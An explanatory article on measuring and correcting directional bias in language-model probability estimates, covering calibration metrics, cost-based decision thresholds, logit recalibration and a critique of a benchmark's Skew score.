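# Can recalibration layers correct directional bias in language model decision pipelines?

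## What is directional bias, and what does a recalibration layer do?

Directional bias is a consistent tendency to state probabilities that are too high, or too low, for a class of events. A weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain ten points too low every day is biased in this sense, while one who misses by ten points in both directions is inaccurate but not biased. This bias now matters in practice because lenders, hospitals, forecasters and public bodies ask large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) how likely something is, and act on the answer. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) describes a model that puts a startup's chance of success at 70% and its chance of failure at 15%. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Cho and Koshiyama put 60 such pairs of questions to sixteen models and found that fourteen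 leaned towards good outcomes and two towards bad ones.

A recalibration layer is a function that takes a model's stated probability and returns an adjusted one, without changing the model itself. Statisticians have corrected other kinds of predictor this way for decades. It is less clear that the method works for language models, partly because their bias may change and partly because there may be no record of how the cases turned out.

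### From case text to action

Suppose a lender wants early warning of business loans that are going to fail. A program writes out each loan file (turnover, debts, missed payments) as text, and a prompt adds instructions and a question. The model returns a probability of failure, and a recalibration layer, if there is one, adjusts it. The software then compares the result with a decision threshold, and an analyst reviews the loan only if the probability is at or above that threshold.

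Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, built the first half of such a pipeline from US census records. Their prompt names the population (US residents, surveyed in 2018), lists one person's attributes in short sentences, and ends with a question that has two possible answers, such as whether that person earned more or less than $50,000. Naming the population matters because one set of scores cannot in general be right for two populations at once.

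The lender could instead tell the model what each kind of mistake costs and ask it for the decision. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tried this with four openly downloadable models and 768 patient records, varying how much worse a missed case of diabetes was than a false alarm. The answers moved in the right direction as each kind of mistake became more serious, and in the right order, in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing. Newer models that reason before they answer probably do better. Still, taking only a probability from the model and accounting for the costs in a separate threshold gives people a number they can check.

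There are two ways to get that number. The first uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the prompt ends where "yes" or "no" has to follow, software can read those two probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. For example, 0.15 for "yes" and 0.60 for "no" gives 0.15/0.75, or 20%. This requires access to the model's internals or a vendor that exposes the probabilities, and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that some vendors expose them for only the 20 most likely tokens. The second way is to ask the model for a percentage and use the one it writes.

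Whether the probability is read from the model's token probabilities or from the number it writes changes the results a good deal. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two readings for 3,228 intensive-care patients, using the open model gpt-oss-120b to estimate the risk of death in hospital. Without reasoning, the token probabilities took 1,375 different values. The written numbers took only 55, and the seven most common covered three quarters of the patients. If a lender used written numbers, a large block of loans could share exactly the same figure, and a one-point adjustment could move all of them across the threshold. When the model reasoned first, the token probabilities were of little use because the probability of the favoured answer never fell below 0.9998. In 72% of cases the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, which the answer token only repeated. For reasoning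 models, Jang and colleagues used the written number instead.

Cruz and colleagues also found that, in models trained to follow instructions, written percentages were better calibrated than token probabilities but slightly less predictive. A recalibration layer is therefore specific to one method of getting probabilities from the model, and a lender who switches from token probabilities to written percentages will probably need a new one.

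### Measuring the error, with and without its sign

A model is calibrated when events to which it gives 30% happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it states. Formally, P(Y = 1 | stated probability = r) = r, where Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The concept comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% range, or 53% of the time, so those forecasts were somewhat low. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. A model that gives every loan the base rate, the share of all loans that fail, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose which loans to review.

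*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) defines directional bias as the average signed error over many forecasts, where signed error is the stated probability minus the outcome. Suppose a model gives each loan in a group a 17% chance of failing. A loan that fails has a signed error of 0.17 − 1 = −0.83, and one that doesn't fail has a signed error of 0.17 − 0 = +0.17. If a quarter of the loans fail, the average is 0.25 × (−0.83) + 0.75 × 0.17 = −0.08, which means the model understates the chance of failure by 8 percentage points.

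Most published evaluations report other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, takes the gap between average forecast and observed frequency in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, with fuller bins counting for more. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, so lower is better. Neither carries a direction. Here are three invented models, each giving one forecast to each of four groups of 100 loans:

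| Loans that failed, out of 100 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 33% | 17% | 33% |
| 45 | 53% | 37% | 53% |
| 70 | 78% | 62% | 62% |
| Mean signed error (points) | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| ECE (points) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Brier score | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.190 |

Model A's predictions tend to be too high, model B's tend to be too low, and model C's have no directional bias, yet all three models have the same ECE and Brier score.

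People do misread these figures in practice. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) re-examines a released decision model whose documentation gave an ECE of about 0.21 and read like a warning against overconfidence. It reports that the model was actually underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Every bin was underconfident, and when all bins err in the same direction, ECE equals the absolute value of the average gap between confidence and accuracy, however the bins are drawn. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *V-ECE* how to divide the error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part.

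A model with a more harmful bias can get a better Brier score. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) gives the example of a disease that affects 20% of patients and is far worse to miss than to treat needlessly. A model that understated the risk scored 0.154, and one that overstated it scored 0.171. Lower scores are better, but doctors who treat anyone with a predicted risk above 5% would do better with the model that overstated the risk.

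### What a lean costs at the threshold

Whether a lean does harm depends on where the threshold sits, and the threshold should follow from the costs. Let p be the true probability that a loan fails. Reviewing it wastes effort only if the loan would have survived, so the expected cost of a review is (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Skipping it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Reviewing is the cheaper choice once p reaches

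t = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave the same rule for medicine in 1980, with the threshold written as harm divided by the sum of harm and benefit. If a needless review costs the lender 1 and a missed failure costs 4, then t = 1/(1 + 4), and the lender reviews every loan with an estimated chance of failure of 20% or more. If the costs were swapped, the threshold would be 80%.

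(The formula assumes that a justified review costs nothing extra. If the lender pays for every review, justified or not, the threshold becomes 1/4, or 25%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, count costs that way, so their figures differ from those here.)

Now take a loan whose true risk of failure is 25%, which is high enough to warrant a review. A model that understates failure by 8 points reports 17%, so the software skips the review. The expected cost of skipping is 0.25 × 4 = 1.00, while the expected cost of reviewing is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The lender therefore loses an expected 0.25 units on that loan, though no one has made a visible mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a threshold worked out from costs is valid only for calibrated probabilities.

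The same thing happens to every loan with a true risk between 20% and 28%, so the lender is in effect using a 28% threshold instead of a 20% one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any constant bias shifts the effective threshold by the size of the bias, and that expected cost rises as the bias grows in either direction. The harm varies among the three invented models. Over the 400 loans, A and C cost the lender 200 units, the same as a perfectly calibrated model, because their errors happen not to move any group across the 20% threshold. Model B costs 225. If the loans had included a group at 15% true risk, A would also have caused losses through needless reviews.

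A model that tends to underestimate risk can be worse than no model. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating everyone only if the people it leaves untreated have an event rate below the threshold. Model B fails that test if the safest group is removed from the table. It then costs 185 units, while reviewing all 300 remaining loans would cost 160.

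A medical example uses the same 20% threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart-disease risk tested on 2 million British patients. Both ranked patients about equally well, but the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other overestimated the risk and selected 206.

Random errors of a few points mostly cancel out over thousands of decisions, but errors in the same direction add up. For example, 1,000 loans with a true risk of 25% each should produce about 250 failures. If the model's error on each loan is random, independent and typically 8 points in size, its forecast of the total will typically be off by two or three loans. If the model is 8 points low on every loan, it forecasts 170 failures, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of loans. Averaging repeated answers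 from the model reduces the random error but not the bias. Random errors can still cause harm in individual decisions, because a loan whose estimated risk falls below the threshold by chance can cost the lender money that an opposite error on the next loan does not recover.

Asking a different model may not help much either. Spiro gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, and found that their signed errors correlated at 0.77 on average. That figure overstates how alike the models are, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. But all three did lean towards "yes".

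### The recalibration layer

A recalibration layer is meant to undo the shift before the threshold is applied. Most layers adjust the logit, the logarithm of the odds, because adding 8 points to every probability would correct the 17% loan but also turn 95% into 103%. The logit is defined as logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% becomes 0, 25% becomes −1.10 and 17% becomes −1.59. Adding 0.49 to every logit moves 17% to 25%, 50% to 62%, and 2% only to about 3%. The usual form is logit(adjusted p) = a + b × logit(stated p). The intercept a moves every forecast in the same direction, and the slope b spreads forecasts away from 50% or draws them closer to it. Platt scaling fits both, while temperature scaling fits only the slope. To choose a and b, an analyst takes past cases that were not used to train the model and finds the values that best match the adjusted forecasts to the labels, which are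 the recorded outcomes. If b is positive, the ranking of the loans does not change, so the lender could get the same decisions by moving the threshold instead. However, the lender would have to work out a new threshold every time the costs changed, whereas Silva Filho and colleagues point out that one good recalibration works for every threshold.

One difficulty with language models is that their bias changes with context. The survey by Silva Filho and colleagues mostly covers predictors that are used in the setting where they were calibrated, which is rarely true of a language model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but the gaps ranged from 38 points too low on one set of loan approvals to 27 points too high on one set of possibly toxic comments. An intercept fitted to the average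 would be close to zero and would correct neither error.

The other difficulty is that outcomes are often missing. A loan can take years to fail. An applicant the lender turned away never has a chance to repay, and when an analyst rescues a loan, nobody learns whether it would have failed. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it to draw a precise calibration curve. If 5% of loans fail, a lender needs about 4,000 finished loans to see 200 failures. If the bias differs by type of business or by the wording of the prompt, the lender needs that many for each type or wording.

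## Can directional bias be measured without outcomes?

A lender who knows which loans failed can measure directional bias by subtracting each loan's outcome from the model's forecast and averaging the differences. Without outcomes, the lender can ask the model separately for each loan's chance of failure and chance of repayment, then check whether the two sum to 100%. This check shows whether the model tends to overstate or understate the probability of whichever event the question names. It does not measure optimism or pessimism, although Cho and Koshiyama's OptimismBench uses it for that purpose in reporting that fourteen of sixteen models lean towards good outcomes.

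### Measuring against known outcomes

Spiro's 568 questions came from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and had resolved between 2019 and 2025. Each model read each question with its background and returned the probability that the event would happen. The average signed error was +0.118 for GPT-4o, +0.071 for Claude Sonnet and +0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Some of the outcomes may have appeared in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain (above 95% or below 5%), which left 414. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.183 on the full set and 0.242 on the 414. Spiro gives signed errors only for the full set and argues that leaked answers make them too small. The flagged forecasts were all within 5 points of the outcome, so they add very little error. If they add none, GPT-4o's average signed error on the other 414 questions is about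 +0.16. That is probably too high, because the filter also removes questions that were just easy for the models, and removing any forecaster's best answers makes its results look worse.

A positive average signed error can come from hedging as well as from a preference for "yes". Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested models on 965 questions about news events, 28.5% of which happened. A forecaster who hedged by answering 50% every time would have an average signed error of +0.215 on those questions, and −0.215 if someone reworded each one to ask about the opposite. Spiro asked every question in one direction, so the study can't separate hedging from a preference for "yes".

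Human forecasters on Metaculus made similar errors. Before ChatGPT launched, their average error by topic correlated at 0.87 with that of the models, though over only five topics. Spiro attributes this to the models absorbing human biases from their training text. Alternatively, events in some topics may have happened less often than anyone could reasonably have expected, which would make both human and model forecasts look too high.

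Few results for newer models show the direction of error. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, but reported Brier scores, which don't show direction. The models do tend to miss on the same questions. Their squared errors correlated at 0.62 on average for events after June 2025, compared with 0.42 for events before 2025, some of which the models could have memorised. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, also without a direction.

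The largest recent signed error comes from a model's forecasts of its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, give a probability for each, and then try them. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the probabilities averaged 61.7%. The model solved nine, or 10.3%, so its signed error was +51 points. Selection may explain part of this error, because including only problems the model rated at 50% or more favours those it overrated. But *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found the same tendency in older models on assigned tasks. Those models still predicted success rates above 50% even after failing half the tasks so far.

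When models answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving a probability, the direction of their bias varies by model. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked yes/no questions about scientific advances in both original and negated form, so that a preference for one answer would show up whatever the truth. They found persistent response biases and corrected the models' accuracy scores for them. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), which tests logic rather than forecasting, found strong biases towards "yes" in some models and towards "no" in others.

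*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts averaged over seven model versions, but its design could not reveal a general tendency to overstate events. Each forecast divides 100% among a home win, a draw and an away win, and exactly one of the three happens, so the signed errors sum to zero in every match, whatever the forecast was. The design could still reveal a preference for particular outcomes, such as home wins.

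Counting outcomes too early can also mislead. A business loan can fail in any month, but it counts as repaid only at the end of its term, so the first loans to resolve are mostly failures. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulates 100,000 events and finds that even a perfect forecaster's predictions look too low when they are scored before every deadline has passed. The same effect probably explains part of another result from Wu and colleagues, whose models dated scientific advances too late, by an average of 9.5 months for GPT-5.4. Every advance in the set had happened by March 2026, so none could have a later date. In Spiro's study, the effect would instead hide some of the upward lean, because a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can usually resolve early only as "yes".

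Even a clean signed error doesn't identify the kind of bias that produced it. ChatGPT 5.6 overstated the chance of a good outcome, solving a problem. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model slightly overstated the risk of a bad outcome, a complication that can follow a brain haemorrhage. The first model may be optimistic and the second pessimistic, or both may tend to overstate the chance of whatever event they are asked about.

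### How inverted pairs work

An inverted pair is two questions, one about an event and one about its opposite. Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas such as business, health habits and public policy. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes, as a whole number from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of reasoning. Separately, it estimates the chance that the student does not pass, from the same text. The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to compare the estimates with. Cho and Koshiyama wrote them so that sensible answers would lie between 20 and 80, and they put each question to each model five to ten times.

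For each scenario they calculate a score called Skew, in percentage points, and then average it over the scenarios:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

In the paper's terms, a model with a positive score is optimistic and one with a negative score is pessimistic. The highest score was +16.6, for GLM-4.7-flash. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4-mini both scored +13.1, GPT-5.4 scored +10.0 and Gemini Pro 3.1 scored +4.2. The only negative scores were −5.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 and −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 2 to 3 points either side of each score, and none of the sixteen intervals includes zero.

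Bad arithmetic does not explain these scores. On 15 control questions that stated the probability, such as one about a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated the stated figure and the average Skew was zero. Two design choices could have affected the scores slightly. Cho and Koshiyama dropped answers of exactly 50, which they treat as refusals, but they report that including them moves no model by more than 1.3 points. They also reviewed any pair whose answers summed to more than 20 points above or below 100 on average across models, to check for lopsided wording. This review was reasonable, but it may have removed some of the effect that the benchmark is meant to measure.

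So the probabilities the models give for an event and its opposite don't sum to 100%, and the error is in a consistent direction. Whether to call this optimism is a separate question.

### What the score identifies

Let p be the true probability of success, and suppose that two biases distort the model's answers. Valence bias, v, moves probability towards the good outcome. Asked-event bias, f, raises the probability of whichever event the question names. Either can be negative. With probabilities written as fractions, the two answers are

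P(success) = p + v + f

P(failure) = (1 − p) − v + f.

The valence term changes sign because a model that leans towards success must lean away from failure. The asked-event term doesn't change, because each question names its own event. Adding the two lines and subtracting 1 gives

P(success) + P(failure) − 1 = 2f.

Both p and v have dropped out. Skew is therefore twice the asked-event bias, and valence bias has no effect on it. To get at v, one has to subtract instead of add:

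(P(success) + 1 − P(failure)) / 2 = p + v.

The left side, the midpoint, is the average of two estimates of success: the one the model gave directly and the one implied by its answer about failure. The midpoint contains v only as a term added to p, which is unknown. A midpoint of 60% could come from an unbiased model and an event with a 60% chance, or from a model that is 10 points too optimistic about an event with a 50% chance. The two answers alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

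We can also see without algebra that skew doesn't measure optimism. If someone relabelled every success as a failure and vice versa, a measure of optimism would have to change sign. Skew would stay the same, since it is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter.

Here are the formula's results for some pairs of answers. The first four pairs are invented, and the last two come from Cho and Koshiyama's paper.

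| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 60 | +20 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | −20 | 50 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 | 77.5 |
| 72 | 20 | −8 | 76 |

If the true chance of success is 50%, a model that puts success at 80% and failure at 20% is 30 points too optimistic, and one that gives the reverse is 30 points too pessimistic. Both score 0 because their answers are coherent, adding up to 100%. A model that answers 60% to both questions scores +20, which counts as strong optimism, even though it gives success and failure the same probability.

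The 70/15 pair comes from the startup example that introduces the problem in the paper. It scores −15, so the paper's formula classifies a model as pessimistic even when it rates success almost five times as likely as failure. The 72/20 pair is GPT-5.4's actual response to the exam scenario. The paper calls it pessimistic too, though the direct answer gives the student a 72% chance of passing and the other answer, a 20% chance of failing, implies an 80% chance of passing.

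Even if optimistic models exaggerate only the chance of good events, the score can't distinguish them from pessimistic models that exaggerate only the chance of bad ones. If the true chance of each event is 50%, an optimistic model might answer 60% for the good event and 50% for the bad one, a pessimistic model might answer 50% and 60%, and both would score +10.

Cho and Koshiyama are aware of part of this. They define Skew as a measure of internal consistency, not of distance from the truth, and advise readers to interpret its size relative to other models. They also attribute GPT-5.4-mini's positive score to "compound overclaim", in which a model rates both success and failure above 50, and not to directional optimism. That is correct, but it applies to every positive score, and the headline table still labels fourteen models optimistic. Comparing models doesn't solve the problem either,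 because the difference between two Skews is twice the difference between two values of f. The paper's comparisons across subjects and languages and between models before and after chat training have the same problem, because they all use Skew.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) applies the same formula more cautiously. It asks 19 models what percentage various probability words stand for, adds the figures for each pair of opposites and subtracts 100. The paper notes that the result describes the pair as a whole and doesn't show which word is off or in which direction.

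### Asked-event bias in people and models

Psychologists have studied similar inconsistencies in people. In support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Spelling out the ways something could happen makes it seem more likely, so the probabilities people give to several separate possibilities tend to sum to more than 100%. For a simple event and its opposite, however, the theory predicts a sum of 100%, so a large Skew departs even from this account of human inconsistency.

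The direction of the bias varies between models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two systems separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied, so the probabilities should have summed to 1. Those from Jev, a model built to return typed decisions, summed to 1.14 on average, which matches the human pattern, while those from Qwen3.8-27B summed to 0.71. Jev's errors also depended on how the question phrased the opposite of a label. They averaged almost zero when it listed the alternatives ("B or C") instead of negating the label ("not A"), though individual answers were off by about as much. An estimate of f is therefore specific to the model and to how the opposite is phrased.

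The problem persists in forecasting systems that search the web. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that one such system, based on GPT-5.1, gave probabilities for events and their opposites that did not sum to 100%.

### The scores, recalculated

Cho and Koshiyama publish the average answers to the success and failure questions for six models, from a smaller run of the benchmark. The paper does not give the midpoints, so the last column below is calculated from these averages using the formula above.

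| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ mostly in that GPT-5.4-mini states higher probabilities for both success and failure. Its probability is 13.9 points higher than Sonnet's for success and 6.9 points higher for failure. The two models are therefore 20.8 points apart on Skew but only 3.5 points apart on the midpoint. Skew counts the asked-event bias f twice, so the gap in f is 10.4 points.

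The order of the models changes as well. According to Skew, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 are optimistic and Sonnet is pessimistic, yet Sonnet's midpoint is slightly higher than theirs. Such small gaps may not mean much. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the midpoints, and elsewhere it reports slightly different averages for GPT-5.4-mini, which would reduce the 3.5-point gap to 2.9.

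The models can still be compared with one another. All six received the same 60 scenarios, so p is the same for each and cancels when one midpoint is subtracted from another, leaving the difference in v. On these figures, GPT-5.4-mini is about 3.5 points more favourable to success than Sonnet. This measures their relative valence bias without any outcomes, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4-mini is too optimistic, Sonnet is too pessimistic, or both are wrong in the same direction.

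At one point the paper describes Sonnet's probabilities of failure as nearly accurate, because they average 48.9%, and its probabilities of success as too low, because they average 43.4%. This treats 50% as the true answer, but no one knows the true answer for invented scenarios. If 43.4% of such ventures would succeed, Sonnet's probabilities of success are right on average and its probabilities of failure are 7.7 points too low.

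### Separating the two biases

The inverted pair is much more useful with outcomes. Suppose 25% of a lender's finished loans failed, and the model had given average probabilities of 17% when asked about failure and 75% when asked about repayment. The answers sum to 92%, so Skew is −8 and f is −4 points. The failure answer implies an 83% chance of repayment, so the midpoint for repayment is (75 + 83)/2 = 79%. The true repayment rate is 75%, so v is +4 points. The model is mildly optimistic and also understates the probability of whatever it is asked about. These two errors add up in the failure question and cancel out in the repayment question.

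Without the outcomes, the lender would see only the Skew of −8. If the lender interpreted that as pessimism and lowered the probabilities of failure, it would worsen an 8-point understatement. Removing only the asked-event bias would help, but it would raise the estimate to 21%, not 25%.

In principle, a lender could also measure valence bias without outcomes by keeping the event the same and changing whether it is welcome. The model would estimate the chance that a business fails, once for a bank that would lose money and once for an investor who has bet on the failure. The loan file and the named event are the same in both cases, so p and f are too. An optimistic model would give the investor a higher probability than the bank, and half the difference would be v.

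It is hard to change who benefits without changing the evidence, since a model might reasonably infer that someone who bets on a failure has information about it. Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or a close friend, and the scores of the two models they tested moved by less than 2 points. But success remained the good outcome in every version, so the experiment provides little evidence about valence.

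*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses the same strategy on a related problem. When a model answers "yes" to a moral question, it may be endorsing the proposal, favouring the word "yes" or picking the option listed first. The study varied each of these independently, across 1.35 million trials with ten models, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer.

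Some errors would pass both tests. A model might understate the risk of restaurant failures because its training text covered surviving restaurants more than failed ones. Its probabilities of failure and survival could still sum to 100% and be the same for the bank and the investor. This error is neither asked-event bias nor, strictly speaking, valence bias, but it also moves loans across the threshold. To find it, the lender has to know how often restaurants like these fail.

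## Does the bias change with subject, wording and language?

The number of recalibration layers a lender needs depends on how much the bias changes from one loan file or prompt to the next. In Cho and Koshiyama's benchmark, changing the model affects Skew far more than changing the subject or the language does, but Skew detects only asked-event bias. Studies that compare a model's answers with the truth have found much larger differences between subjects and between languages, and a question's wording can also change the answer.

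### Subject

Cho and Koshiyama break Skew down by subject for six models, with ten scenarios in each subject:

| Subject | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini Flash 3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | +9.4 | +6.3 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| Business | +15.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +4.8 | +3.7 | −6.5 |
| Everyday | +14.7 | +9.3 | +8.3 | +8.1 | +3.4 | −6.4 |
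| Health habits | +19.9 | +10.1 | +6.5 | +7.6 | +5.3 | −10.2 |
| Public policy | +11.0 | +11.0 | +7.4 | +1.6 | +3.5 | −11.6 |
| Projects and work | +18.9 | +13.7 | +7.1 | +5.8 | +6.0 | −5.7 |

Skew is twice the asked-event bias, so GPT-5.4-mini overstates the probability of the event a question names by about 5 points on academic questions and 10 points on health questions. The average over the six subjects is about 7 points. If a layer subtracted that average from every answer, its correction would differ from the bias in each subject by less than 3 points.

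The two models' answers to questions about keeping up or dropping an exercise routine differ by about 15 points on average. The paper says they differ by 30 points on the question about keeping it up, which is the gap between +19.9 and −10.2 in the health row. This overstates the difference because that gap is the sum of the models' differences on both questions.

Many of the differences between subjects could be due to chance. Haiku's Skew appears to change sign, from −0.7 on academic questions to +8.3 on everyday ones, but it varies a lot between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. If subject made no difference, the highest and lowest of six ten-scenario averages would still typically be about 9 points apart, which is the gap in the table. For GPT-5.4-mini, chance would typically produce a gap of 7 points and the actual gap is 10.5, so there may be a real effect. The academic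 score is the lowest or second lowest for all five models with a positive overall Skew. However, all five answered the same ten academic scenarios, so the agreement could be due to those particular scenarios rather than the subject.

Cho and Koshiyama also estimate how much of the variation in Skew comes from each source. In the main text, the model accounts for 35.3%, the individual scenario for 24.2% and the subject for 3.7%. In the appendix, which uses slightly more question pairs, the figures are 38.6%, 20.0% and 1.4%. They don't explain the discrepancy, but the order is the same in both. The remaining 37% to 40% comes from particular models responding differently to particular scenarios, and from random variation between runs.

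Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias is primarily a property of the model. The model is the largest single source of variation, but it explains well under half of the total, which limits what one correction per model can do. If a layer removed GPT-5.4-mini's average Skew, the typical size of its Skew on a single scenario (the root mean square) would fall from about 16 points to 9. Haiku's would fall only from 13 to 12, because its Skew is small on average but varies widely between scenarios.

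A low share for subject also doesn't rule out errors that differ between subjects. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's study, GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy were too low on some tasks and too high on others, though estimating its own accuracy is a different task from predicting whether a loan will fail.

Little evidence shows how signed forecast errors vary by subject. Spiro's breakdown covers 259 resolved questions in five topics, or about 50 per topic. With errors as scattered as GPT-4o's, an average over 50 questions has a margin of error of about ±11 points, nearly as large as that model's overall lean of 11.8 points. A study of this size could easily miss a difference between topics that would matter to a lender.

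### The contents of the case file

Adding one sentence to a scenario can change a model's estimate much more than changing the subject does. Cho and Koshiyama wrote two versions of each scenario, one with a favourable sentence added and one with an unfavourable sentence. For example, a startup's founder either had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a startup. The estimates for the two versions differed by an average of 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sign of Skew stayed the same for both models.

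This swing may not be a bias, because a founder's experience is evidence about a startup's prospects and a good forecaster would change the estimate too. The scenarios are invented, so no one can say whether 20 points is too much.

Another of the paper's tests does show a fault. As evidence accumulates in one direction, the estimated probability should move steadily in that direction, but in English, between 28% and 33% of the comparisons for five models went the wrong way. A recalibration layer can't repair this, because it receives only the final number. Two loans that both come out at 30% get the same adjustment, even if one would have come out at 45% without a reassuring sentence from the loan officer.

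Information about the base rate matters even more. The bias disappeared on the control questions that stated the probability. These included questions about dice and playing cards, and one about a venture capital firm that invests in 10% of applicants. A model can answer them by copying a figure or doing a simple calculation, but for a real loan it has to form a judgement from turnover, debts and missed payments.

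Fitting a correction to questions with known answers avoids the wait for outcomes, but the layer would learn to change nothing and would pass on the full bias when real loans arrived. If the lender later added the failure rate for the applicant's industry to the loan file, the bias might shrink, and the old correction would then be too large. Cho and Koshiyama describe intermediate versions of their questions, with vague hints such as "most applicants are rejected", but they report results only for the two extremes, and most real loan files fall between them.

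### The wording of the question

If a model gives different answers to two paraphrases, it may have understood them differently. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that a proposal and its negation make a better test, because logic determines how the two answers should relate.

The way a question is negated can affect a model's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that…?" with otherwise identical ones beginning "Is it not correct that…?". Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of the first kind correctly and 17.5% of the second. In ordinary English, the second wording often invites agreement, so the model may have answered a different question from the one the researchers intended.

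On the same benchmark, the preference for "yes" or "no" varied widely between models. Each model's score is its accuracy on questions where "yes" is right minus its accuracy on questions where "no" is right, so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1 and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The 29 models ranged from +0.84 to −0.66. The direction was inconsistent even within the Qwen3 family, where the 0.6-billion-parameter version scored +0.84, the 4-billion version −0.57, the 8-billion version +0.28 and the 14-billion version −0.39. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so the scores may be more extreme than in normal use.

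Three of these models are also among Cho and Koshiyama's sixteen, and all three lean the opposite way in that study. GPT-5.4-mini and gpt-oss-120b lean towards "no" on the logic questions (−0.34 and −0.32) but overstate the named event when they give percentages. Sonnet leans slightly towards "yes" (+0.10) but understates the named event. The tasks also differ greatly, so the answer format may not be the only cause. Still, a lender shouldn't assume that a correction for one format will work for another.

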